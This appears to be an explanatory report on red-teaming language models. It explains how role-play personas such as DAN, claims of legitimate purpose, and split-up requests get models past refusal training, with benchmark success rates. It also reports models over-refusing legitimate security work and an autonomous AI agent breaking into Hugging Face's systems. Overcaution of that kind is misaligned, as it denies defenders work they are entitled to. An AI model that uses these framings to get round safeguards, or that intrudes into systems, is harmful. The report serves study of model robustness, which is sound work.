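# Role-play, Benign Disguise and Decomposition in the Generation of Red-Team Tasks for Language Models

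## What a red-team task is and why its framing is varied

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave so that the people responsible for it can fix its faults. It began in military war games and spread to cybersecurity, where specialists attack an organisation's computers with the owner's permission, and only later to AI. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

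Much of the work of red-teaming a language model is writing tasks that ask the model for something its developer has trained or instructed it to withhold. The writer of a task chooses both what forbidden result to seek and how to present the request. The request can be made bluntly, placed inside a story, given a respectable reason, or split into pieces that each look harmless. Models often refuse one of these versions and answer another, so evaluators write many versions of the same request or have a program do it.

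### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing (pretraining). They then train it on examples of instructions with good answers, which makes it an assistant. The model learns to refuse through further safety training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic recipe, in which developers fine-tune the model, or continue its training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, using harmful queries paired with refusals.

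Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared the basic recipe with two others, one that adds written reasoning to justify each safety decision and one that trains the model to prefer some responses over others. In three open models of eight or nine billion parameters, the choice of method changed how the model computed a refusal internally. No method met all three of the researchers' goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. They caution against treating any of these methods as a solved defence.

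A model trained to refuse harmful requests learns partly from their wording. Xue and colleagues call the cues in the training queries that come to set off a refusal "refusal triggers". Some triggers are harmful in themselves, while others just happened to occur in harmful queries. A model that has learned the accidental ones will also refuse harmless requests, which researchers call overrefusal. The same mechanism suggests that a model could answer a harmful request because the request lacks the familiar cues.

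In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave the company's refusal-trained model o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. Refusal training makes the model judge the user's intent from the prompt, which is poor evidence of intent.

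OpenAI's replacement, which it built into GPT-5, assesses the response instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, one scoring model rates a response for safety, *s*, and another rates it for helpfulness, *h*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe response therefore gets no reward, however useful it is, while a harmless partial answer can get a substantial one. In a controlled comparison on prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, the new training improved safety on dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. This ought to weaken the influence of framing, but framing still matters because, under the same policy, the model should refuse even general, otherwise permissible information when a user states an intent to do harm.

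### Target, judge and threat model

Automated red teaming needs a program that writes the tasks, a system that receives them and something that scores the replies. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls these the attack model, the target model and the judge model. The program that writes the tasks is more often called the generator, and its output is a candidate task until somebody checks it and admits it to an evaluation. The target may be a bare model or a finished product with filters and standing instructions around it. The judge may be a person or another model.

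*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses *P* for a base prompt that states the forbidden request. A transformation *τ* turns it into a new prompt, *P′* = *τ*(*P*). The target *L* produces a response *R* = *L*(*P′*), and the judge *J* scores the response 1 if the attack succeeds or 0 if it fails. The plain request is the special case in which *τ* changes nothing.

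The judge scores the response against *P*, the original request, not the disguised version. If the request is disguised as a story, the model may write a good story without fulfilling any of the original request, and the attack fails. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early and influential study, used a third verdict of "unclear" for responses that neither refused nor addressed the original request.

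A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill, time and money they have. Chouldechova and colleagues formalize it as the criteria for success, a distribution of goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The choice of threat model determines what a test can find. MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared AI benchmarks, assumes an attacker who sends a single text prompt and reads a single reply, with no view of the model's internals or hidden instructions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) states this limit explicitly. Its results therefore do not apply to an attacker who works over ten messages.

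*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes common failures in red teaming, including testing only the model, ignoring easier routes to the same end, and imagining adversaries without evidence from real ones. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team likewise argues for emulating real attacks on the whole system, not just the model.

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "jailbreak" for any prompt that a user writes to get round safety constraints, whether or not it works. From here on, this report uses the word only for a way of presenting a request that gets a model to do what its safety training or rules should make it refuse. A prompt that tries to do this but fails is called an attempt. The narrower sense is more useful for counting results.

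### One goal, four presentations

Suppose a museum runs a chat assistant on its website. The museum has set the opening date of its next exhibition but has not announced it. The assistant's instructions contain the date and an order to keep it secret. A red team wants to know whether visitors can get the assistant to reveal the date.

Nobody is harmed if they do, but the example has the parts of a serious test: a rule, a result that the rule forbids, and a check that leaves little room for argument. Researchers also use tasks like this. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) included one in a student red-teaming exercise, with a hidden word in place of a date.

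The goal of the task is the forbidden result, here the opening date. The framing is the role, story, stated purpose or division into parts used to present that goal. With no framing, the user asks when the exhibition opens, and the reply shows whether the model follows the rule when the user applies no pressure.

Under a role-play framing, the user asks the assistant to play a character or continue a story in a setting where an opening date would naturally come up. The rule still applies, even though the date would be given as part of the fiction. Under a benign-context disguise, the user asks about the real exhibition and gives a professional reason for needing to know. The reason may be false, and the assistant cannot check it.

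With decomposition, the user never asks for the date. They ask about the season, then the day of the week, then what else is on in the city at the time. Each answer looks like small talk, but together the answers identify the date. Because no single reply contains the secret, a judge that reads replies one by one will record a failure each time, even though the attacker has succeeded.

Other researchers make the same distinction between goal and framing under other names. The MLCommons documents distinguish a hazard, the kind of harm that may result, from an attack, the mechanism used to cause it, and treat the two as independent dimensions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) keep attacker goals separate from 67 techniques that they call primitives. This separation allows controlled experiments. If the goal stays fixed while the framing changes, a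 change in the result comes from the framing or from chance, and repeating the test can help show which.

In practice, the goal and the framing are not fully independent. A pretext of authorised security testing suits a question about software better than one about an exhibition. Decomposition works better on a date, which can be split into season, month and weekday, than on a one-word password, which has fewer parts. A generator that combines every framing with every goal will therefore produce some tasks that make no sense.

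### Two explanations of why framing can matter

The usual explanations come from Wei and colleagues, who studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 in 2023. Those models are long obsolete, but later work still relies on these explanations.

They called the first of these ideas competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims are usually compatible. A prompt can make them conflict, so that refusing would go against what the model has learned about following instructions or about how such a text normally continues. When the museum's assistant has accepted a part in a story, staying in character conflicts with following the rule about the date.

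Wei and colleagues tested the idea by taking prompts that created such a conflict and changing only the element responsible for it. On 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, the success rate of one kind of prompt fell from 22% to 6%, and that of another fell from 25% to 0%. The samples are small, but the hypothesis predicts these drops.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can understand kinds of input on which it was never trained to refuse. This happens because pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does. One example is Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read requests encoded this way, and it gave harmful answers to 3% of them. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34%, because its ability to read Base64 made it vulnerable. Decomposition may exploit a similar gap, since safety training can include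 many direct requests for confidential information but few conversations in which a secret leaks out through a series of small questions.

The researchers could not see the models' training data, and they admit that they confirmed these hypotheses only indirectly. The two also overlap. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a harmful request disguised as an educational question as an example of competing objectives. The same request would be an equally good example of mismatched generalisation if the safety training contained few harmful requests that looked like lessons.

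Sometimes a framing works because an honest person would say the same thing. The museum's own press officer, for example, may really need the date. Neither explanation quite captures this difficulty, which also appears in OpenAI's pyrotechnics example. A model that answers a request based on a false claim of this kind has perhaps made a reasonable guess about an ambiguous request, and more of the old kind of safety training would only make it refuse the press officer as well.

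### Why one wording per goal is a poor test

If refusal depends on framing, the result of a test with one framing depends on both the model and the framing. In tests that Wei and colleagues reported in 2023, the framing changed which model looked safer. A popular role-play prompt succeeded on 75% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play. When a program split up the sensitive words in each request, the attack succeeded on 34% with GPT-4 and 59% with Claude. With plain requests the models barely differed, since GPT-4 answered 3% and Claude none. For every one of the 32 requests, at least one of the attacks tested worked on Claude.

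The newest large comparison comes from the MLCommons benchmark of October 2026. Maple and colleagues sent eight models with publicly downloadable weights 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories. They then sent the same requests transformed with known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

Reframing the requests raised the rate of unsafe responses much more for some hazards than for others. For violent crime, the rate rose from 1.56% (three of 192 responses) under the plain wording to 16.67% under attack. Across all hazards, the range narrowed from 1.56–20.31% to 14.78–22.66%. After reframing, the rates for violent crime and sexual content were only one percentage point apart, though someone who had tested only the plain wording would have concluded that these models had a problem with sexual content and almost none with violent crime.

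Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes of wording. The benchmark has no usable figure for "content framing and deception", the category closest to benign disguise judging by its name, because the automated judge could not handle it.

MLCommons picked requests that most models in a screening round had answered safely, and it tuned each attack for success on a few development models, so the gap applies to well-chosen attacks on requests that models usually refuse. The judge also made many errors, which is one of several weaknesses of attack success rates as a measure. The direction of the result is easier to trust than its size. Giarrusso and colleagues found the same direction with a small Italian model, where plain requests succeeded in 6.4% of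 conversations and the seven families of technique succeeded in 9.4% to 17.2%.

Reframing does not always help the attacker. Three of the larger models in the MLCommons test, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. They may be robust, or they may have failed to interpret the transformed prompts. The judge may also have failed to interpret their replies, or the models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. An easy way to check the last possibility is to put a harmless request in the same framing. When Wei and colleagues did this in 2023, Claude v1.3 refused the harmless request too, so it had been reacting to the role-play rather than the goal.

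Some current systems hold up across a wide range of framings. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tested leading models with 1,000 random combinations of their 67 techniques and 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the goals in at least one dangerous domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Against Grok 4.5 they found 63 universal jailbreaks by random search and 385 with expert guidance, and against Gemini 3.1 Pro they found 18 and 231. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding none across so many framings is much stronger evidence of robustness than the same result from one wording would be. The tests used only fixed prompts, not attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

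Evaluators can't test every framing, so they have to sample. FAR.AI counts more than 100 million valid combinations of the 67 techniques, before multiplying by the number of goals. To sample sensibly, evaluators need to know which framings really differ.

### How taxonomies file the three framings

Several taxonomies of jailbreak techniques exist, and they disagree. Giarrusso and colleagues sort the techniques into seven families: impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. The MLCommons taxonomy of February 2026 has four families and classifies role-play, disguise and decomposition quite differently.

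| Framing | Giarrusso and colleagues | Maple and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A role or persona for the model | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Overt carriers, alongside direct orders to override the rules |
| A benign context around a harmful request | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Composition and ordering |
| Fragments for the model to recombine | Cognitive overload | Composition and ordering |
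| Gradual escalation over several turns | Data poisoning | Out of scope |

The disagreement comes partly from different purposes. Giarrusso and colleagues wanted to describe real conversations, which usually mix techniques, so they let one conversation carry several labels. MLCommons wanted a benchmark whose coverage an auditor could check, so its rules assign each prompt to one category by its dominant mechanism and set aside prompts that have none. Maple and colleagues also worried that, without such rules, familiar role-play templates would crowd out lesser-known techniques, and that a model might then appear to improve only because the mix of attacks had changed.

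The labels can mislead readers because their meanings vary between studies. "Data poisoning" ordinarily means tampering with a model's training data, as it does for MLCommons, but Giarrusso and colleagues use it to mean steering a conversation. Their success rate for impersonation covers both role-play and benign disguise, so it isn't directly comparable to a rate for role-play alone.

The rest of this discussion uses a simpler division, based on what the user presents to the model. *Role-play framing* means asking the model to speak as a character or to work inside a fictional world. *Benign-context disguise* means presenting a harmful request as legitimate work, such as research, teaching or authorised security testing. Asking the model to play a scientist is therefore role-play, while claiming to be a scientist is disguise. *Decomposition* means dividing a harmful goal into parts that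 each look harmless, whether within one prompt or across turns, sessions or models. Gradual escalation counts as decomposition only while each step looks harmless, so a conversation that ends in an openly forbidden request no longer qualifies.

A task can have more than one of the three labels. If a visitor tells the museum's assistant that she is a journalist, then asks first about the season and then about the day of the week, the task carries both the disguise and decomposition labels.

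## Role-play and fictional framing

Role-play keeps the goal of a request but changes who is speaking or the world in which they speak. Testers may give the model a human role, tell it to be a different AI without rules, or place the request inside a story, game or hypothetical. A single prompt can combine these methods, but they alter the request in different ways, and some are much closer to honest fiction than others.

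### A person, another AI, or a story

Suppose the museum's assistant has been told to keep the date of the next exhibition secret, and a visitor who wants the date asks it to play a retired curator gossiping with an old friend about the exhibition. The curator in the scene was never told to keep the date secret, and in most scenes of this kind would reveal it. A model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to do the same. Role-play isn't suspicious in itself. Language learners practise with a pretend waiter, and the museum might want its assistant to play a historical figure for visiting children.

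The visitor could instead change the rules that supposedly govern the answer by telling the assistant that it is now another program, to which the museum's instructions do not apply. Giarrusso and colleagues call this form "virtual AI" and, following earlier work, divide it by whether the imagined system is superior to the real one, its opposite, or just an alternative. Safety training teaches the assistant to refuse when speaking as itself, and this may carry over poorly when it speaks as another system. The form overlaps somewhat with legitimate writing, since novelists also write about rogue computers, but a computer in a novel talks to other characters rather than answering the user's real question.

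A story, game or hypothetical does not have to give the model a character to play. The visitor might ask for a scene in which two guards discuss the calendar, or ask what would happen if the secret were already out. The reply is then dialogue or supposition, and the assistant no longer asserts anything. Pretraining data includes a lot of fiction about crime and violence, where such passages are normal, and a refusal would interrupt the story.

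A request for fiction is the form of disguise closest to honest work, because crime writers need criminals who sound competent. A useful test is whether the story needs the true detail. If an exhibition's date is secret, the assistant can invent one without harming the scene, so a judge has to compare any date in the reply with the real one. Many harmful goals have no such simple check. For example, technical dialogue in a thriller can be vague, wrong or usable, and a judge without expert knowledge may not be able to tell which.

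The borders between framings are also untidy. Giarrusso and colleagues, for example, file games under benign context, not under fiction.

### Why a character changes the answer

The helpful assistant is itself a character. A model learns many characters in pretraining, and later training teaches it to favour this one. To find out how firmly models stay in that character, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes as it writes. In all three, the activations varied most along a range from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was close to the consultant end.

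The researchers then assigned the models personas that were likely to go along with harmful requests. The models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions alone. The personas were in the system prompt, which the product's operator normally writes, so these rates may not apply to personas that a user types into the chat. When the researchers shifted the activations towards the assistant's end, harmful responses became much rarer. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, rather than refusing.

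The choice of character matters too. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant's usual voice, the more often a harmful answer followed, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon led to more harmful answers. A single success rate for "role-play" therefore averages over very different roles.

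Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found evidence that fiction does not hide a request's harm from small open models. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and measured the average difference between a model's internal states for the two, first without role-play (*r*) and then with it (*δ*). The score ⟨*δ*, *r*⟩ / ‖*r*‖² gives the share of the original difference that remains under role-play, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 none.

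When role-play overturned a refusal, the score was still 0.75 to 0.80 on the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the point where the answer begins. When the model refused despite the role-play, the score at that point was 0.26 to 0.30. So the network still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction was much weaker by the time the model started to answer.

Refusals returned when Chowdhury and colleagues restored the missing difference, which is better evidence of a causal link than the scores alone. But some related edits also made the models refuse harmless requests more often, by 87.4 percentage points in one model. Lu and colleagues got better results with a gentler method that let activations vary freely within the assistant's normal range and corrected them only when they fell below it. This cut harmful responses to persona prompts by nearly 60%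 in two models without lowering their scores on tests of ability.

Both teams needed access to the models' internals, so they used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Their results show how role-play can work, but not how often it works on the strongest commercial systems.

### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known role-play prompts told ChatGPT to speak as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), an AI that did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 as jailbreaks. The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording, and the group around the original DAN prompt was the earliest and most widespread. Its first example appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023.

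Most of the people who shared jailbreak prompts were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, almost four in five did so only once. The prompts grew longer over the year and mixed more techniques, so role-play was already becoming one of several in 2023. The basic DAN prompts averaged 426 tokens (words or pieces of words) and did little besides describe the character and repeat that it had no rules. A later group averaged 934 tokens and added false claims of special access, among other things.

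Shen and colleagues also found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. A filter that looks for role-play would therefore also flag many harmless prompts.

To measure success, they took five prompts from each of the eleven largest groups and combined them with 390 questions from areas that OpenAI's policy restricted. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average. The questions alone succeeded 41.0% of the time, largely because the model seldom refused questions on subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice. For questions about illegal activity, adding the prompts raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%. Not all eleven groups relied mainly on role-play, so these figures describe the jailbreaks of the time in general.

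By November 2023 the same jailbreak prompts succeeded only 10.3% of the time, while the plain questions still succeeded 41.6% of the time. The new version even refused to add one and one when the sum came inside one of the failed prompts. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard. Whatever the cause, the model reacted to the jailbreak prompt rather than the question inside it, much as Claude v1.3 had done with harmless requests in role-play earlier that year.

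### What students reached for in Rome

Giarrusso and colleagues recorded what people try when they have little time and can choose their own methods. They recruited 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome and gave each a two-hour session with Minerva-7B-instruct, a model trained on Italian and English. The students worked mostly in Italian on nine tasks. In some, they tried to elicit gender or ethnic bias, private data, dangerous information or invented facts. In others, they tried to get the model to break an arbitrary restriction, reveal a hidden word or disclose its instructions.

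The exercise produced 1,364 conversations with about three adversarial prompts each, and 185 of the conversations (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers then labelled every conversation by hand with the techniques it contained.

| Family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
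| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning (steering the conversation) | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Automatic attacks (ready-made triggers from earlier research) | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Impersonation and fiction appeared in 51.0% of conversations, more than any other family. They also appeared in 105 of the 185 successes (57%), mainly because the students used them so often. Three other rows in the table have rates within about two points of theirs, and ready-made triggers did better.

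The 51.0% includes benign-context framing. Role-play in the narrower sense was combined with other techniques 331 times, more than any other technique. In 240 of those cases, the students asked the model to play a different AI rather than a human character, as in the DAN prompt more than two years earlier.

DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations (31.8%). The researchers call DAN the most effective composite strategy, excluding the arbitrary-restriction task, which students beat 48% of the time. With only 22 conversations, a standard 95% confidence interval is roughly 16% to 53%.

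The success rates of 15.1% for impersonation and 6.4% for plain requests suggest that impersonation helps, but the students chose their own techniques. They may have used plain requests on different tasks, or as a quick first try. The plain-request figure is also based on seven successes, and three more would have raised it to 9.1%. Most conversations carried several labels, so a successful prompt that mixed a role with conflicting goals counts as a success for both families.

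The numbers are thus a good record of one group of students' habits but a poor guide to the models most people use now, which are far more capable than Minerva and have had much more safety training.

### Role-play against current models

The old templates now rarely work on the best-defended models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) applied six fixed transformations, including DAN-style role-play, to 7,826 harmful goals and tested them on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models judged the response harmful. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%).

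Franco gives no separate success rate for role-play, but the totals give an upper bound. Each goal had exactly six attempts. Even if every success had come from the DAN-style version, its success rate would have been about 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

Attacks on the same goals succeeded more often when another model rewrote each request persuasively, using strategies that included appeals to authority, role-play and hypotheticals. These attacks succeeded on 3.00% of goals with Opus 4.8, 0.42% with Fable 5 and 7.63% with Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Franco did not run the fixed templates on Fable 5.1 and attacked it with a different model from the one used on the others, so the size of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that each release will resist framing better than the one before. Franco mentions a novelist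 writing a violent scene as one of the framings that worked on Fable 5.1.

Longer conversations leave more room to develop a character. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, compared five multi-turn attack strategies on 15 closed models. "Role-play / persona adoption" had the highest success rate, at 29.89%, and gradual escalation the lowest, at 20.04%. Cisco, which sells AI security products, deliberately included difficult prompts and tested the models without the filters that surround a finished product. The role-play label may also cover attackers who pose as someone else, which is disguise rather than role-play.

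The choice of model mattered far more than the strategy. Within each of the five strategies, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. Defences also vary widely in tests that go beyond role-play. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its July tests, reported that a reliable jailbreak cost more than a hundred times as much for some leading models as for others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although testers eventually broke every system they tested.

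### Outdated, or an ingredient?

The argument that role-play is outdated is based on fixed, famous prompts. Developers can collect these from public websites and train against them, which worked well for GPT-3.5 in late 2023 and Claude in 2026. An evaluation made up of old DAN prompts will now mostly measure whether a developer has seen them. If few of the prompts succeed, that is poor evidence that the model can handle an unfamiliar story.

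Role-play may still work, particularly against open-weight models. In version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses from these models more than twice as often as the other techniques with usable figures. MLCommons also still includes role-play among the framings its attack generator uses. Weakness in open-weight models matters even if the leading closed models resist these attacks, because people can run a downloaded model without the filters a company might place around its own service.

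More of the evidence fits the view that role-play persists as one technique combined with others. The students in Rome mostly combined it with something else, and Giarrusso and colleagues class DAN itself as a mixture of fiction and conflicting goals. The prompts Chowdhury and colleagues used to study role-play all set it in a professional context, so they also contained some disguise. Franco's persuasive rewrites are mixtures too.

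Finding role-play in a successful prompt doesn't show that it contributed to the success. It may have been included out of habit, and another part of the prompt may have made the model comply. None of the 2026 figures for closed models separates the effect of role-play from that of the rest of the prompt. Evaluators could measure it by removing only the role from a mixed prompt and running it again on the same goals, as Wei and colleagues did with other elements in 2023. They could also make harmless requests in the same fiction to check whether a model has merely learned to avoid stories, which would make it less useful to anyone who wants help writing one.

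## Requests disguised as legitimate work

A visitor who wants the museum's secret opening date can give the assistant a respectable reason for needing it instead of asking it to role-play. Such reasons are harder for a developer to handle than role-play, because many people who give them are telling the truth.

### Purpose, identity and permission

In a benign-context disguise, the user claims a purpose for the answer, an identity or someone else's permission, and often more than one of these. The visitor might say that she is preparing a lesson on how museums plan their year (purpose), that she is the museum's press officer (identity), or that the director has cleared her to know the date (permission). In cybersecurity, the user usually claims to own a computer system or to have its owner's authorisation to test its defences.

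Even a true claim may not establish that a request is legitimate. A real press officer can leak a date, and a real teacher can change her mind about how to use what she was given. Permission comes closest to establishing it, because an act is often allowed only with permission. Security firms are paid to break into networks, which would be a crime without the owner's consent. In its rules for security customers, OpenAI therefore counts dual-use work as abuse when the user does it "without proper authorization".

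A disguise makes a claim about the real world, while a request for fiction does not. If the visitor asks for a scene with a gossiping curator, everyone knows that the curator does not exist, so the request contains nothing that could be a lie. Plenty of other users could truthfully make the same claim that a disguise makes. A receptionist who doubted the press officer could ring her office, but the model usually has no way to check the claim because it sees only what she typed.

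Bayes' rule gives the weight that such a claim deserves:

odds(honest, given the claim) = odds(honest) × *P*(claim | honest) / *P*(claim | dishonest)

The fraction is large only if honest users make the claim much more often than dishonest ones. Anyone who learns that a claim works can type it, and the fraction then falls towards 1. The security group Cisco Talos studied logs in which attackers made such claims. The fraction can even drop below 1 if honest users seldom explain themselves. The starting odds still matter, though. If nearly everyone who asks a certain question is honest, helping may be right even when the claim is worthless as evidence.

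### Why a test also needs legitimate requests

A port scanner finds open ports, the points where a computer accepts network connections. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) point out in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that security teams use it to learn which ports to close, while criminals use it to look for a way in. Both may type the same request. A model that sees only the words has no basis for treating them differently, so it either helps the criminal or refuses the security team.

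A developer can stop criminals from getting help by disguising harmful requests as legitimate work if the model is trained to refuse both the disguised requests and the legitimate ones they resemble. A test made up only of harmful requests would record this as an improvement. For example, a model that refuses 100 harmful requests and 100 legitimate ones would get a perfect score if the test counted only the harmful requests.

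| | Model helps | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0 (harmful compliance) | 100 (correct refusal) |
| Legitimate request | 0 (correct help) | 100 (over-refusal) |

On the harmful requests alone the model is perfect. On the whole test it is right half the time, no better than a coin.

Evaluators pair harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same subject. For FORTRESS, a benchmark on national security and public safety, experts wrote 500 adversarial prompts, each with a benign counterpart. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), a vendor's account of its own model, scores the two sets separately, out of 100, which shows a gap that an average would have hidden. The model got 67.0 for safety on the adversarial prompts and 96.4 for helpfulness on the benign ones.

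The choice of benign twin determines what the comparison can show. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a later benchmark with the same design, the benign prompts share keywords or topics with the adversarial ones but have clearly innocent intent. A model that refuses one of them is reacting to its subject or vocabulary. These twins reveal less about disguise, because a well-disguised request also looks innocent. The hardest control would be the same text sent by an honest user, but no model could tell the two apart. A fair pair has to differ in the model's input, for example in how much detail the user wants or whether the request names somebody else's system.

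*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has benign, dual-use and malicious versions of each of its 115 tasks, matched for subject, level of detail and difficulty, and includes four paraphrases of each dual-use version. Averaged over 20 models, 53% of the dual-use sets drew only safe answers, 21% drew only unsafe answers, and 25% drew a mixture. Rewording therefore changed whether the answer was safe in a quarter of cases, even though the goal and the apparent intent stayed the same. A red team that compares professional pretexts needs to test several wordings of each, or it may attribute to the pretext a difference that came from the phrasing.

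With both kinds of request in a test, evaluators can also separate a model's judgement from its caution. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did this with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use for studying decisions under uncertainty. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then

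*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means that refusals separate harmful from safe requests better. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more readily, whether or not the request is harmful. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of safe ones has a *d′* of about 2 and a *c* of 0. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 50% of safe ones looks much safer on a misuse test, but its *d′* is also about 2. It differs only in its *c*, which is about −1.

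Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models different standing instructions and sent them the same requests. Average *c* was 0.55 when the instructions stressed answering and 0.30 when they stressed refusing, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. More explicit instructions about how to be careful mostly made the models refuse more of everything, lowering *c* from 0.51 to 0.36 while *d′* stayed almost level, at 2.36 and 2.41. The three leading commercial models in the study answered only about 30 requests each, so the finding rests mainly on open-weight models.

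### What refusal costs defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models released in 2024 on 2,390 prompts, all legitimate, from an American college competition in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, where refusals include vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (tightening a system's settings against attack) and 34.3% for analysing malicious software.

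The models were more likely to refuse students who said that they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, against 11.6% of the others. Among requests containing a word such as "exploit", the figures were 50.0% with such a mention and 28.7% without. Perhaps students explained themselves mainly when a request looked bad, and the models refused because of the request rather than the explanation. To test this, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

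That supports the researchers' suggestion that the models had come to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers describe rephrasing prompts that the models had refused, and the models might have answered some of those on a second try anyway. Claims of permission and attack vocabulary together also predicted refusals little better than chance, whereas a classifier that used the overall meaning of the prompt predicted them well. With models of that generation, claiming authority didn't reliably help either attackers who lied about having it or defenders who did have it.

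A more recent case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later said its own models were involved. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the real attack commands they had to submit for the analysis. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers.

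In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) used the case to illustrate a wider complaint that guardrails meant to protect the general public get in the way of legitimate security work. Bianco calls this friction the "safety penalty". Each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the job by hand during an emergency. Attackers avoid the penalty by choosing a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback model ready.

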